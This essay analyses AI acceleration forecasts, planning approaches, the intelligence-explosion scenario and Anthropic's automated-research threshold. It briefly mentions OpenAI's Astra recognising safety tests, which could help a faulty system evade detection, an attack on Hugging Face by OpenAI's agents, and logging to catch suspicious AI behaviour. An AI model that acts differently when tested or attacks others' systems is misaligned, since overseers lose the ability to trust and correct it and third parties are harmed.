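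The best comparison is between Erdil and Kokotajlo, because Patel asked both about the same target. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil attributes the gap to their different views on how far AI could keep speeding up its own research with a fixed stock of chips. The models of automated research also differ on this feedback loop.

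Some of the AI Futures Project's methods predict an SAR without any further speed-up, so the disagreement isn't only about acceleration. One method extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, in a straight line and predicts an SAR by the end of 2027. A sceptic would have to argue that the recent pace won't last, or that good taste as measured in the model isn't enough to replace human researchers.

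The choice of target matters less to forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development. If an SAR can quickly build a TED-AI, as Kokotajlo expects, the milestones will come close together. Without such a feedback loop, AI could match the best AI researchers years before it can do most other jobs.

Comparing medians makes this dispute look larger than it is. Suppose full automation would soon follow an intelligence explosion, and Erdil raised his probability of an explosion before 2029 from 20% to 50%. That one change would move his median date for full automation from 2040 to about 2029.

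## How planners use the premise

Planners have to make decisions before forecasters agree. A government that needs four years to set up an inspection agency has to decide now whether to start, while well-informed people still differ by a decade about when machines will do all human work. Some planners assume that acceleration will continue. Others treat it as one of several scenarios, or choose a measurement in advance and act when it reaches a set value.

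To compare these approaches with invented figures, suppose that preparing for very fast progress costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if it came. Planners who assume fast progress will prepare without asking how likely it is. Those who treat it as a scenario will prepare if they think its probability is above 5%. Under the scenario approach, Erdil, who gives about 20% to AI that beats any expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo, who gives over 50%, would both prepare. If preparing cost $8 billion, the cut-off would be 40% and only Kokotajlo would prepare. Planners who wait for a trigger spend nothing if fast progress never comes, but suffer the whole $20 billion of damage if the trigger goes off too late.

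### Assuming that acceleration will continue

John Smart's *Introduction to Foresight* borrows its method from biology. We can predict an oak's general form from its acorn, but not where each twig will grow. Smart calls the predictable side of such a process development and the unpredictable side evolution, and he thinks societies and technologies have both. By his rule of thumb, about 95% of any healthy complex system looks random and locally controlled, and only 5% is predictable over the long term. He puts acceleration in the predictable 5%. He argues that life keeps adding networks, each much faster than the last, from genes to nervous systems to culture, and that self-improving AI is next.

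In an essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Smart (2026) lists six things people should do in response to accelerating technology. They include helping frightened friends adapt, supporting AI companies that are open about their work, and choosing a personal AI that its user can control. His most precise advice is a "two-source rule", under which people never let a single AI make a critical decision. Instead, they consult two or more competing systems and pause if the systems disagree.

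People who take acceleration for granted can start acting at once, and some of what they do will be useful anyway. The two-source rule would be worth following even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. (It works best when the systems make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are wrong only 1% of the time, but systems trained on much the same text probably share many errors.)

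People who accept the premise usually go wrong by treating every event as confirmation of it. When OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a version of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug its own training, Smart concluded that humanity had crossed the threshold of recursive self-improvement. Eight months later, METR found that AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers. Believers also extrapolate growth rates a long way. Smart cites estimates that computing for small, local AI systems is growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for large, central ones, and that local AI will be more capable by 2031. At 20-fold a year, local computing would grow 3.2 million-fold in five years.

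More dangerously, a planner may assume that the trend will also remove the risks. Smart expects rogue or unreliable AI to die out because it is useless to the wider network, and calls this "a source of comfort, not fear." But people can retire only the faulty systems they notice, and OpenAI's Astra often recognised safety tests, an ability that could help a faulty system avoid detection.

In *The Foresight Principle* (1995), the Australian futurist Richard Slaughter treats foresight as a human capacity for weighing the consequences of present actions, detecting problems early enough to avoid them and imagining futures that people want. On this view, one of the main questions foresight should answer is whether to have a technology at all. Smart, by contrast, regards some version of a future built on personal AIs as inevitable and asks only which next steps would best help it along.

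Smart does think people will have power within that future. He cites Erica Chenoweth's finding that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement involving 3.5% of the population, and expects personal AIs to mobilise that many people without anyone having to march. But her research covered people who took part in person, often at some risk, and a government might take much less notice of citizens who had only instructed their software.

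### A century of progress in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. A planner can use this as a scenario without agreeing that it is likely.

The estimate starts with how fast the supply of artificial researchers could grow. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

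For as long as machines do little research, their rapid growth hardly shows in the total. Once they match the human contribution, it dominates. With human effort at that moment set to 1, the trends give:

| Years after machines match people | Human effort | Machine effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 25 | 26 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 625 | 626 |

For a rough calculation, suppose that ideas get harder to find, so effort must grow by 4% a year just to hold progress steady. Suppose also that some work is duplicated, so speed rises only with the square root of effort, and going ten times faster takes a hundred times as much effort. A century of progress would then take about four years if machine effort grew 25-fold a year, and about seven years if it grew fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the effective computing power for training could grow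 fivefold a year over a decade before reaching its limits. If speed rose only with the fourth root of effort, fivefold growth would produce slightly less than a century of progress in ten years.

So the estimate can hold even if growth is much slower than the recent trend. It is more likely to fail because of steps that extra researchers can't shorten, such as waiting five years to see whether patients in a drug trial survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. The decade might therefore bring far more than a century's progress in mathematics and far less in medicine. The estimate also depends on machines reaching the human level of research effort, and on the cost of running a machine that can do expert research falling as quickly as the cost of running a 2022 chatbot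 did.

To show why such a decade would be hard to govern, they replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

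The scenario mainly changes the timing of decisions. A government that expects good AI advisers might sensibly leave many problems for them to solve, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it can't do this with problems that arrive before the advisers do, or with solutions that are possible only beforehand. An agreement to share power is one such solution, presumably because a country that has already won the race has little reason to sign. They therefore recommend spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies now, removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, and starting work on laws for digital minds and for property in space. Rules about who may own an asteroid would be of little use if progress stays slow, so the case for drafting them early is that it takes little effort, not that rapid progress is likely.

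Planners can easily start to treat a scenario this vivid as the plan. People find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each added event makes it less probable. Planners can also write several scenarios that all share the same doubtful assumption. For example, fast, medium and slow versions of an intelligence explosion don't help if AI research speeds up but everything else continues at its old pace.

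Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan present a scenario of that kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations, which change much more slowly than models, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They urge governments to reform institutions, and call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

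MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that institutions change too slowly, while Kapoor and his colleagues expect that slowness to delay AI's effects. Both can be right about different effects. A hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures will delay both the benefits and the mistakes of a better diagnostic model. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't depend on any institution adopting them. Planners who expect institutions to slow AI's effects should still prepare early for harms that don't depend on anyone's cooperation.

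### A trigger at twice the earlier rate

Waiting for a measurement avoids the need to settle the probabilities in advance. The best-known trigger for acceleration is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July, its threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic sets two conditions:

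1. It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

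Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress starts with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

In February, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. Staff were already reporting a fourfold gain in their own productivity in March, so if Anthropic had meant productivity, the threshold might have been met more than half a year earlier.

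### Has Anthropic reached it?

On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was then telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that four days later the company amended its prospectus to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a document saying that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document's concerned a single model and the prospectus's concerned the company's direction.

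It is much less clear whether Anthropic has already *observed* a doubling. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate is too imprecise to show whether it has. The estimate also compares recent progress with an average over earlier models, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress, which can only leave the multiple the same or make it smaller. The second condition is easier to meet, because AI only has to have plausibly contributed to the doubling. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, which is more than the condition requires.

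Letting expectations count makes sense when measurements arrive late. Benchmark scores cover models that have already been developed, and a trend across three generations takes even longer to establish. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had once recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than scores. According to Zinner, the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. The prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

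### What the company must do

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to take on ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It will also assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings. It must publish reports on all this, with review by at least one outside expert body with no financial interest in the company. One item is already done. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company's automated search for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons passed a comparison with the outside hackers it pays to do the same work.

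Anthropic recommends much more for the industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced states and controls that bind even a company's chief executive, but it says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It does promise to delay development if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

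Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was stricter on paper, committing the company to pause if it reached a new level of capability without adequate protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy also had an escape clause for cases where competitors failed to take similar precautions. They point out that when reaching a threshold triggers burdensome measures, the company doing the measuring has a reason not to declare that it has reached it. Milder consequences remove that temptation, but then the declaration changes less. They warned that under the new policy the company would still largely be "grading its own homework," but on balance they preferred it because it was more honest about what Anthropic would do.

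OpenAI has proposed a different kind of trigger. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends comparing companies' models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when predicting the next piece of text. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor AI better, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

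A limit on a score is simpler to apply than a test for acceleration, because nobody has to establish a baseline or decide how much of the progress came from AI. Companies would also know the score before they finished turning a model into a product. But the number is hard to choose. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, so a limit there could be far too strict or come too late.

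### Does belief in unstoppable technology discourage steering?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who think AI will inevitably transform society create competitive pressure to get there first. The earlier game between two wary AI companies shows how this could happen. With those payoffs, a company would slow down only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do so too. If talk of inevitability lowered its estimate from 70% to 60%, it would race. Its rival would then have good reason to race as well, and each would have been right to doubt that the other would slow down.

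Anthropic's decision to abandon its promise to pause looks like a real example. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." But the company also had commercial reasons to keep going, and Williams and Freund had thought it was unlikely to pause anyway. We can't tell from this case how much the belief itself contributed.

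Other evidence suggests the opposite. In 2026, many of the people most convinced that AI was accelerating were trying to slow it, including the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible but insists that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model, and The Straits Times reports that staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown because he trusted market forces, and he did not argue that technology was unstoppable.

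These are a few prominent people, and fatalists who gave up on influencing the technology would leave few records, so the belief may still have discouraged others. Among those who acted, it seems to have narrowed their aims. Smart asks how to help the transition along, and Amodei asks for waiting periods and inspections. Neither wants to stop building the technology, though Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.
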